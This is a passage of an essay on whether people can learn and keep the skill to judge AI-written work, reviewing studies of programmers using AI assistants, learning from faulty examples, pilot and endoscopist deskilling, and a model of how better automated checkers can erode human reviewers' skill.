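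Such differences may arise partly from how models learn. *The Generative AI Paradox* suggests that training a model to reproduce text rewards understanding only indirectly. A model has also been trained on solutions to an enormous number of problems, so it may be able to reproduce a solution that a person would have to work out. By working it out, the person would learn something about why it works that the model might not.

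Models also have no real counterpart to the years a programmer spends writing code, breaking it and reviewing other people's. The closest thing in these studies is Lu and colleagues' comparison of Qwen models before and after further training that rewards correct solutions. The training made the models much better at solving problems and also better at grading unrelated models' answers, though they accepted more of their own wrong ones. Practice at solving problems may have improved their judgement of others' work, but the training may also have taught them to follow grading instructions or check their reasoning, and Lu and colleagues didn't train a comparison group only to grade.

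## Can people learn to judge work they have never done?

Programmers usually learn to spot faults while writing programs of their own. If AI writes the programs, beginners will have to learn this some other way. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) came closest to testing what happens when people write less of the code themselves.

### An experiment with an unfamiliar library

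Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several jobs at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

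Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio, but not writing code, because Shen and Tamkin didn't want syntax errors to affect the scores. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, programmers who had been given AI for the earlier task averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. (The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group had finished the earlier task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

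The experiment is much more useful for the question of oversight because its quiz left out code writing. People who had just practised writing Trio code would obviously have done better at writing more of it. The quiz instead tested whether they could find errors and say what code does, as an overseer must, and they still did better than the people who had used AI. This was true even though four of the 26 who worked without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI completed.

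The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the typical AI user ran into one. In Trio, for example, a programmer who leaves out the word "await" may create a job that never runs, and Python prints a warning. Someone who has had to work out what that warning means will probably notice a missing "await" in other people's code, but a programmer whose AI-written code worked the first time didn't get that practice.

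If this is right, people learned to judge Trio code by running into errors and resolving them. A programmer could also learn this way from someone else's broken code. The experiment had no group that only repaired or reviewed code, so it can't show whether that would have worked as well. The AI users are a poor substitute for such a group, because nobody told them to check the assistant's code and about a third never asked it to write any.

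### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
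| Delegated all the writing to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with a question or two, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people with the highest average had the AI write their code, as the delegators did, but then asked it questions about the result. Two people are too few to show that anyone can learn to judge AI-written code by asking enough questions about it afterwards.

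But the participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask follow-up questions when they could be finished may be more curious, or may already know more, and might have scored 86% without AI too. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and had the lowest scores, but they may have asked for help because they were struggling from the start. Anthropic says this part of the study doesn't establish that any pattern of use caused people to learn more or less. The top group also had only two people, so putting one person in the wrong group could change its average a lot.

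Self-selection matters less for testing the claim that people *must* write code to understand it, because a few genuine exceptions would refute it. The five people who had the AI write code and also asked it to explain averaged about 75%, higher than the average for the group without AI. But they may not be genuine exceptions, because they had written plenty of related code, even if they hadn't written much Trio code. All the participants had written Python for at least a year, and 18 of the 26 with AI had used asyncio, an older library that does a similar job.

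Retyping the assistant's code seems to have taught people no more than pasting it. Nine AI users pasted the code and nine retyped it, which took longer, but the two groups had about the same quiz scores. So if writing code helps people learn, it is probably because they have to decide what comes next.

### One session, one library and a chatbot from 2024

Skill at judging code normally takes months or years to develop, and this experiment lasted about an hour. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it might have measured what people happened to remember. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than they would if their jobs depended on it.

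*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment in which 55 students took a quiz immediately after programming and again later. Students who had worked without AI did better both times. On the later quiz, 41% of those who had used AI couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. However, recalling code is a poor measure of the ability to find faults in it.

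Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do, because agents leave less of the work to the user. That seems likely for people who approve whatever the agent does. But GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might give better explanations to people who ask for them.

The experiment was also narrow because it covered only one library, Trio. But Trio was new to everyone, so the experiment could follow people as they started learning to judge something, which comparisons of experts with beginners can't do.

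### Code people wrote and code they asked for

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested fault-finding more directly in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short program alone and another with a language model's help. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen.

| Program | Planted faults found | Average time per fault | Share of marked faults that weren't faults |
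|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 60 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 s | 12.7% |

People are better at finding faults in a program they wrote, partly because they remember what they wrote. Participants said they had recognised from memory 59% of the faults they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in the programs they had written with AI. An engineer who remembers her original line can see that someone has changed it without understanding either version. Her memory won't help with a program that an AI has just written, because she has no original to remember.

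People who had the AI write a program were still better placed to judge it than people seeing it for the first time, because they had read the instructions, written prompts and tried to make the program work. Those who relied heavily on the model's code and copied the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults, although they had chosen to work that way rather than being assigned to it.

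In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a game similar to noughts and crosses and randomly assigned them one of two AI tools. One group had an agent that edited the code directly. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code.

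Some of the agent's users examined its edits more closely than others. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, and the six who sometimes moved on without responding to the edits averaged 62%. Even the more careful students scored below the chatbot group's average. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this kind of reviewing may never replace writing code, but that goes further than their evidence, because clicking "Accept" on each file doesn't require anyone to look for a fault or explain how the code works.

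The agent's users also did worse on only three of the four kinds of question. They did no worse at predicting how the game would behave if someone changed a piece of its code, which is perhaps the closest of the four to what an overseer needs to know. The largest losses may therefore be in remembering the code and saying what it is for.

### Osano's case for constructing first

In *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), the mathematician Bob Osano argues that students should learn to do a kind of work before they hand it to AI. He questions the idea that AI could do routine mathematics while students concentrate on judgement, because he thinks judgement develops through the routine work. Students come to understand functions by working with them, and a method of proof by trying it, failing and trying again. If AI does that work from the beginning, they may never learn enough to check it.

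He concludes from this that students should construct before they delegate, and delegate only what they can verify independently. The second principle doesn't always require the first, as his own example shows. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a list of numbers, not all zero, that the matrix multiplies by a single number. Suppose an AI claims that the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] multiplies (1, −1) by 3. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2), or (1, −1), so the number is 1, not 3.

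Osano says that a student who couldn't have found an eigenvector can still confirm one this way, but says elsewhere that a student who couldn't construct the eigenvectors can't run the check. The first claim is correct. Finding the eigenvectors of this matrix normally means setting up and solving a quadratic equation, while checking one takes four multiplications and knowing what an eigenvector is.

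His other example has no such check. Suppose a lake can support 10,000 tonnes of fish, and that a small stock with plenty of room would grow at a rate of 40% a year. In a standard model, the stock grows fastest at 5,000 tonnes, when it adds 1,000 tonnes a year. An AI might therefore recommend an annual catch of 1,000 tonnes. The arithmetic is right, but if a bad winter reduces the stock to 4,500 tonnes, it will add only 990 tonnes a year while the boats keep taking 1,000. The stock will then shrink a little each year, which slows its growth further, until it collapses.

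Osano says that only a student who has worked through the model could see this danger, but his example shows only that she has to understand the model. She might also come to understand it from a graph, a teacher's explanation, or the history of a fishery that collapsed. The dispute is about whether these would work as well as solving the equations.

People who are less worried often point to calculators. Teachers once feared that pupils who used them would lose their mathematical ability, and Osano accepts that this largely didn't happen. Schools put more emphasis on number sense, such as recognising that 19 × 21 can't be 4,000. He thinks calculators were safe because pupils had learned the basics first, and because a calculator couldn't choose a model or write a proof, so pupils still had to learn to do those things. AI can attempt all of them. Calculators are reliable at arithmetic, whereas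 AI can give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

These differences are good reasons not to be reassured about AI by the example of calculators. But the example doesn't support Osano's first principle either. If pupils generally learned some arithmetic by hand before they relied on calculators, we can't infer from their success what would have happened to pupils who never did. And because calculators rarely make mistakes, pupils seldom needed to spot them, which is the skill an overseer of AI needs most.

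Osano says the most important limitation of his proposal is that nobody has proved students must construct proofs before they can judge them. He says the apparent dependency may result from how mathematics has been taught. If every mathematician learned to check proofs while learning to write them, their experience can't show that checking depends on writing. He recommends that students construct proofs first as a precaution until there is better evidence.

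### Learning from other people's work

Osano's own account of how people learn contains some evidence against requiring judges to have done the work themselves. Researchers have long found that beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. An unguided beginner can spend so much effort searching for any solution that she learns little about why the right one works. Osano replies that worked examples help only when students explain the steps to themselves and later solve problems of their own. A reviewer could explain the steps to herself without solving any problems.

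In Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure," some students learned more when they struggled with a problem before receiving instruction, even though the groups that learned more had produced worse solutions during the struggle. The attempt followed by an explanation helped them, and they didn't need to be able to produce acceptable work at that stage. A future overseer might likewise benefit from trying to write database changes even if she never became good at it.

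Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, gave undergraduates a short booklet that taught them to ask how each line of a proof followed from earlier ones. These students then understood a new proof better than students without the training, and in one experiment the advantage was still there about three weeks later. Their eyes also moved back and forth between lines more often, as research mathematicians' eyes do. The training covered only reading proofs, although the students had presumably written some in their courses. The tests measured understanding rather than the ability to detect errors.

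Reviewing other people's work can also improve a person's own. In *Learning by Reviewing* (2011), Kwangsu Cho and Charles MacArthur had some undergraduates rate and comment on other students' papers while others only read them. The reviewers later wrote better papers than the readers, evidently because they had to find problems and suggest solutions.

Learning from faulty examples is harder for beginners. Suppose a solution gives the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards as 4/52 × 4/52. A student who knows some probability may see that the second fraction should be 3/51, because the first draw leaves three aces among 51 cards, and remember the mistake. A beginner may learn the wrong method. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) found roughly this pattern in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*. Faulty solutions to probability problems helped students who already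 knew a fair amount, while those who knew little did better when someone marked the errors.

In *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum* (1988), David Klahr and Sharon Carver taught children a method for finding faults in simple programs. The children learned to describe what had gone wrong, think of what kind of fault could cause it, and look where that fault would be in the program. They became better at debugging and at correcting written directions unrelated to computers. But they had also been writing programs, so they weren't trained in inspection alone.

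The evidence on whether people can learn to judge work they have never done comes from studies of simpler judgements. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar (1987) studied telling male chicks from female ones, a skill that professionals take a long time to learn. After reading brief instructions on what shape to look for, beginners went from slightly better than guessing to about as accurate as experts on a set of photographs. Shigeru Watanabe (2010) trained pigeons, which can't paint, to tell children's paintings that adults considered good from ones they considered bad, and the birds could then sort paintings they hadn't seen before.

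These results show that some people can learn to judge some kinds of work without doing it. They are weak evidence about code or proofs, where faults rarely have a single visible form. An expert had also worked out beforehand what the beginners should look for, as one had for the online workers who rated surgeons.

### Making people think about the work

Doing the work may help people learn to judge it mainly because it forces them to engage. Programmers whose code doesn't run have to find out why, but a reviewer can approve code without understanding it. If engagement is the main reason, other ways of forcing people to engage should also protect their learning. Researchers can test this by assigning people different ways of using AI instead of letting them choose.

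*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering from lecture slides, with or without AI. On a later test without AI, students who had been given a structured way of questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher, while those who had used it as they pleased scored only 0.09 higher. Since the students didn't choose their groups, the guidance probably caused most of the difference. However, the test measured knowledge of the subject, not the ability to find faults in engineering plans.

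Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary pupils. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor lowered their marks on a later mathematics exam, but access to a tutor that gave only hints did not. This is good evidence that the way people use AI matters. The experiment can't separate the effect of producing work from the effect of engaging with it, because pupils who got only hints still had to solve the problems.

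A better test would have people explain code they haven't written. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes a trial with three groups of 26 learners: one without AI, one with unrestricted AI, and one that had to explain how the AI's code worked before it could go into the program. An AI judge rejected explanations that described only what appeared on the screen. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) gives results for what appears to be the same trial, in which 18 of the 26 learners without AI succeeded, as did 16 of the 26 who had to explain. A difference of two people could easily be chance, but a trial this small could also easily miss a larger real difference.

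On this evidence, producing work is probably one way to make people engage with it, not a strict requirement for learning to judge it. Requiring explanations and practising on faulty examples could partly serve the same purpose. But almost everyone in the studies of code and proofs had already done some work of the same general kind, so the studies don't show that someone who has never written a program could become a good reviewer of programs.

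Doing the work also has a practical advantage, because beginners make plenty of mistakes without anyone having to arrange them. If the online shop stopped having its junior engineers write database changes, a specialist would have to collect or invent faulty changes, let the engineers run them on a copy of the database, and make the engineers explain what went wrong. That might train good reviewers, but it would take up some of the time the shop had hoped to save by using AI.

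## Does the ability to judge fade without practice?

An engineer at an online shop who learned to judge database changes by writing them may never write another once AI writes them for her. Whether the shop can still rely on her judgement in five years depends on how quickly it fades and which of her old activities maintained it.

Before the AI arrived, she wrote code changes, searched colleagues' changes for faults that nobody had pointed out, and found out afterwards whether her verdicts were right. An AI that writes the code replaces only the writing. If a second AI lists possible faults, she may stop searching for them herself. If that AI also corrects the faults before anything runs, she will seldom learn which ones she would have missed. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of use, might result from losing one of these activities but not another.

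### Recognising and recalling

A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), found that unused skills decay faster in tasks that are cognitive or demand accuracy than in physical tasks. That is discouraging for overseers, whose work is mostly cognitive and has to be accurate.

The ability to judge work might still outlast the ability to produce it, because people can usually recognise more than they can recall. Someone who can't think of the Spanish for "spoon" may still know what *cuchara* means when she reads it. Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people for *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), all of whom were studying Spanish or had studied it at school up to 50 years earlier. Most of the former students had hardly used it since. Their Spanish declined for three to six years and then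 changed little for decades, and they recognised more words than they could recall.

Similarly, an engineer who could no longer write the command that moves orders to another customer might still understand it when she saw it. But the dangerous change in the shop leaves out a step rather than including a wrong command, so to notice the fault she has to recall that the step belongs there. Recognition that lasts for decades would therefore help her more with visible faults than with omissions.

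Pilots show a similar division between skills. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and then tested them. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. The pilots had stopped every kind of practice at once, so the experiment can't show which kind had been maintaining those abilities.

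### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots had flown an average of 623 hours each in the previous year, but with automation handling much of the work. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to keep in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

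Automation had therefore taken over most of the producing. It had also taken over much of the search for faults, because an alert system normally monitors the instruments and reports failures. The pilots were still supposed to judge what the automation did, for example by checking the computer's calculations against their own rough estimates.

Casner and colleagues found that the pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. While approaching the airport area with the autopilot and flight director off, they went off course on 1 of 48 assignments and strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude on 5 of 48. With the automation on, the figures were 0 and 1. The main exception came after an abandoned landing, when the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two kinds of manual flying.

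The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the radio beacon they needed, and 15 could fly to it. But seven misplaced the point at which a pilot who can't land must give up and climb away, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such errors.

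The test closest to an overseer's job involved faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the alert system and then introduced three failures. The table shows the share of pilots who responded in each way.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
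| Altimeter lagging behind | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases but identified it in only 37, often too late. When the airspeed readings were false, all but one pilot let the aircraft approach a stall, the point at which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The pilots' ability to notice a fault had therefore faded less than their ability to explain it or deal with it. An engineer might likewise still sense that a change looks wrong after she can no longer say why or write a replacement.

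The experiment doesn't measure how much any of these skills had faded, because nobody had given the pilots the same tests before they came to rely on automation. It also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. Pilots may always have found these failures difficult. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in refresher training did no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

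About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). This fits the idea that supervising a machine attentively keeps mental skills in use, in which case judging could be a form of practice. But the pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator may simply be less attentive in general, and 16 pilots are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

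### Colonoscopy after AI arrived

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, small growths on its lining. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist has to decide whether each box is right and find any polyps the AI missed. To find those, she has to search the bowel as she would without AI, so this part of judging the AI's work is nearly the same as doing the work herself.

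In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

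However, the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without AI. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, and 47% of the colonoscopies counted after its arrival took place without it. The endoscopists also went on removing polyps and could still learn from laboratory reports which ones were adenomas. They had practised for an average of nearly 28 years, so it would be surprising if using AI for about half of their colonoscopies over a few months had made them much less skilled.

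A change of habit seems more likely than a loss of skill. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite eye-tracking research in which AI users moved their eyes less while inspecting the bowel. They suspect that endoscopists wait for the AI's cues instead of searching systematically. An endoscopist who kept this habit on a day without AI would find fewer adenomas, even if she could still find as many as before by searching systematically.

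The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the difference, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. A change in patients can change the adenoma detection rate without any change in skill, because the rate doesn't account for how many patients had adenomas, which nobody knows. The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, though there were too few to rule out a moderate fall.

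Three of the researchers describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed beside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinicians, but missed a trial published in June.

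### Colonoscopy after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with AI taking over part of their search, and then without it again. Six of the endoscopists had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

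The table compares the two studies' unaided results. An odds ratio below 1 means detection was less likely after exposure to AI.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Later unaided period | While using AI on other days | After AI was removed | After AI was removed |
| What counted | Any adenoma or cancer | Any polyp of at least 5 mm | Any polyp of at least 5 mm |
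| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Later | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group, but their data don't rule one out. The interval for the experienced endoscopists goes down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower their detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. The researchers had planned for at least 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point improvement with AI. The less experienced group did only 476 in the last phase, and three of its members did 25 or fewer.

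The two studies also used different measures. The Polish endoscopists may have mainly missed adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which would fit with the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The Norwegian measure would not have detected a similar loss, but neither study tested this explanation directly.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling could disappear once people stop using AI. A habit of waiting for the AI to mark polyps would probably fade this way, whereas someone who had forgotten what a flat polyp looks like would need to learn it again. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the same endoscopists on AI-free days while they still use AI on others, and again after removing it entirely, which neither study did.

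The experienced Norwegians may also have paid too little attention to the AI to lose skill by relying on it, since they found polyps in 26.7% of colonoscopies with AI, no more than without it. The less experienced endoscopists found more with AI (39.5%), but they were still learning, and their last phase came on average about 17 months after their first. Ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

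A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues has the same problem. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that endoscopists who were already good improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this a reassuring signal. The finding is somewhat reassuring, but endoscopists can improve over three years for many reasons.

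Surveys can't settle the question, because people may not notice that their judgement is fading. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times over about six months (21, 36 and 23 people). By the last survey, nearly all of them used AI daily. Participants were less confident that they could prove an AI's solution correct than that it was correct, particularly on harder problems. They were estimating their own ability, and the study didn't test whether they could find faults in a solution. Some participants joined or left between surveys, and there was no comparison group without AI, so the results can't show that using it made anyone worse at checking.

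### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

Organisations choose how much practice their staff get, and good automation may give them a reason to provide less. Suppose the shop buys an automated checker that inspects every database change, and the engineer uses its report when she reviews them. Gan and Gan model how much such an organisation would spend on keeping her skilled:

1. Her skill and the checker each provide independent evidence about whether a change is faulty.
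2. The more evidence there already is, the less any more of it improves detection.
3. A better checker therefore reduces how many extra faults her skill catches while the checker is working.
4. Skill fades unless the shop pays for practice or training, and it pays only as long as the faults caught are worth the cost.
5. So the shop with the better checker pays for less practice, and the engineer has less skill when the checker fails.

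The second and third steps are easier to see with numbers. In the model, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of the separate ones. Suppose the engineer's own d′ is 1.5 and the shop could raise it to 1.8 by training her. If she wrongly flags 5% of sound changes, the model gives these detection rates:

| Evidence available | Faults caught with d′ of 1.5 | Faults caught with d′ of 1.8 |
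|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 44% | 56% |
| With a weak checker (d′ of 1.5) | 68% | 76% |
| With a strong checker (d′ of 4) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

With the training, the engineer catches about 12 more faults in every 100 if she works alone and about eight more with the weak checker. With the strong checker, she catches roughly one more in 800. A manager might reasonably decide that gain isn't worth a week of her time.

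Gan and Gan then simulate organisations that keep making this choice. They assume, for illustration, that skill fades by 15% per period and that each organisation bears the full cost of the errors it misses. In the simulation, the checker works for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Detection while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
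| Weaker | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Stronger | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a model with invented parameters, and a "period" has no particular length. They show that the effect is possible, not how large it would be at any real organisation. The organisation with the strongest checker has given up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch only slightly more errors than people with no specialised training, who would catch 12.6%.

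Nobody in the model is careless. Over the long run, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only while the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% on average, compared with 23.0%. The strongest checker may be a good choice if it rarely fails and errors are no more common when it does. It would be a bad choice for the shop if a major database upgrade both disabled the checker and introduced new faults.

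The conclusion also depends on treating skill and checking as substitutes. Some tools could make expertise more valuable, for instance by producing warnings that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool might encourage an organisation to train people more. The model also assumes that practice maintains the ability to detect errors, but it doesn't specify what kind of practice is needed, such as writing changes or reviewing them.

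### Keeping skill in reserve

An organisation could plan to retrain its staff once the checker fails, but training takes time. Gan and Gan give a simple example. Suppose that people need a capability of 1 to catch enough errors, that they keep 90% of their capability from each period to the next, and that new training starts to help four periods after the failure. A team that starts at exactly 1 will fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729 before help arrives. To have at least 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

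1 / 0.9³ = 1 / 0.729 ≈ 1.372

So on the day the checker fails, the team needs 37% more capability than the task requires. If training took eight periods to help, the team would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.1, times the required capability. It would need less if reviewing changes by hand during the failure kept people in practice, or if trainees were already due to finish sooner. The 10% loss per period is again an assumption, and the studies of pilots and endoscopists don't give a real figure to replace it.

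Reviewers could also flag changes more readily while the checker is down. In the simulation, the worst-prepared organisation catches 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when its false-alarm rate is allowed to rise from 5% to 20%. The reviewers are no better at telling errors from sound changes (d′) but have a lower threshold for flagging (the criterion). The organisation would have to delay many sound changes, which may be acceptable for a week but not for a year.

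### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators in some dangerous industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactors, under which a licensed operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a practical test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

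To fly a type of aircraft, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. Some evidence suggests that such recent practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, recent flying predicted skill at flying a precise approach by hand better than total experience did. But the researchers didn't assign the pilots different amounts of practice, so those who flew more often may have differed in other ways.

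A rule that counts landings mainly protects hand control, which held up best in the 747 simulator. It does little for keeping track of position or diagnosing a faulty instrument, where the pilots had more trouble. Older rules took this difference into account. Casner and colleagues note that pilots could go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but they lost the right to fly by instruments after six months.

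Encouraging practice without measuring it may achieve little. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had little way of knowing how often pilots did so.

### Could practice in judging be enough?

The shop would save the most time if its engineers could stay good judges by reviewing changes and never writing any. None of these studies tested that, because none had people stop producing work but keep searching for faults regularly and unaided, with feedback on their verdicts. The study of 747 pilots came closest, since the pilots were supposed to keep checking the computer's work, but a separate system alerted them to faults and some evidently let their minds wander.

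The Polish endoscopists searched without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, repetition alone didn't prevent it, so unaided reviewing may not always preserve the ability to judge. Feedback might have helped. An endoscopist usually never learns that she missed a polyp, because the laboratory can examine only the ones she removed.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation, and auditing performance with and without AI separately. They also argue that not every lost ability is a harm. In their view, a clinician who no longer has to scan each frame for polyps can focus more on inspecting hidden parts of the bowel or deciding on treatment. The loss becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Losing those skills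 is a different problem from automation bias.

Gan and Gan propose a scheme for reviewers that is modelled on the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without automated help, take regular unaided tests, and work under supervision if they fell below the standard. The tests could use planted faults, as in Leike's method for testing AI critics, and each reviewer could then see which ones she had missed.

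In the shop, this would probably preserve much of the engineer's ability to find faults like the planted ones, because she would practice the search itself and have to recall which steps belong in a change. It would do less to keep her able to take over the work. The pilots who had stopped navigating by hand could mostly still operate the radio, but nearly all made mistakes when they had to manage the whole task. Similarly, an engineer who only reviews changes could find the missing step and still take hours to write a safe replacement. At least the specialist the shop keeps on call would therefore need regular practice writing changes.

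Detecting a decline in reviewers' skill would also take large tests. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leave a standard error of about 0.25 in d′. In their illustration, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.65 who had no practice for one period would fall to about 1.53, a drop of less than half the standard error. If a shop gave each engineer ten planted faults a year, the engineers could lose a good deal of skill before their scores showed it.

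## What skill does responsibility demand of the person who signs off?

A shop can measure how well its engineer finds faults, but before it can fairly hold her responsible for what she approves, it must decide how well she needs to find them and what else she must be able to do. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do when they can recognise reasons and act on them.

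### Recognising a reason and acting on it

Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. A responsible person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. She doesn't have to act on them every time, as long as the way she made her decision could have led her to act differently given a strong enough reason. Someone who knows he should stop drinking but orders another drink is still responsible, provided that something, such as a call from the hospital, would have made him stop.

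Suppose the online shop's engineer rejects a database change that would delete ten orders but sees nothing wrong with one that would delete ten thousand. Nobody could make sense of that pattern, so she apparently doesn't recognise the loss of orders as a reason to reject a change. Someone who can't read code and approves everything is in a worse position, because nothing in a change could lead them to reject it.

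This account covers only control. Fischer and Ravizza treat what a person has to know as a separate condition of responsibility, and an overseer has to meet both conditions. She may care a great deal about losing orders, but that won't affect her decision if she can't see that a change will delete them.

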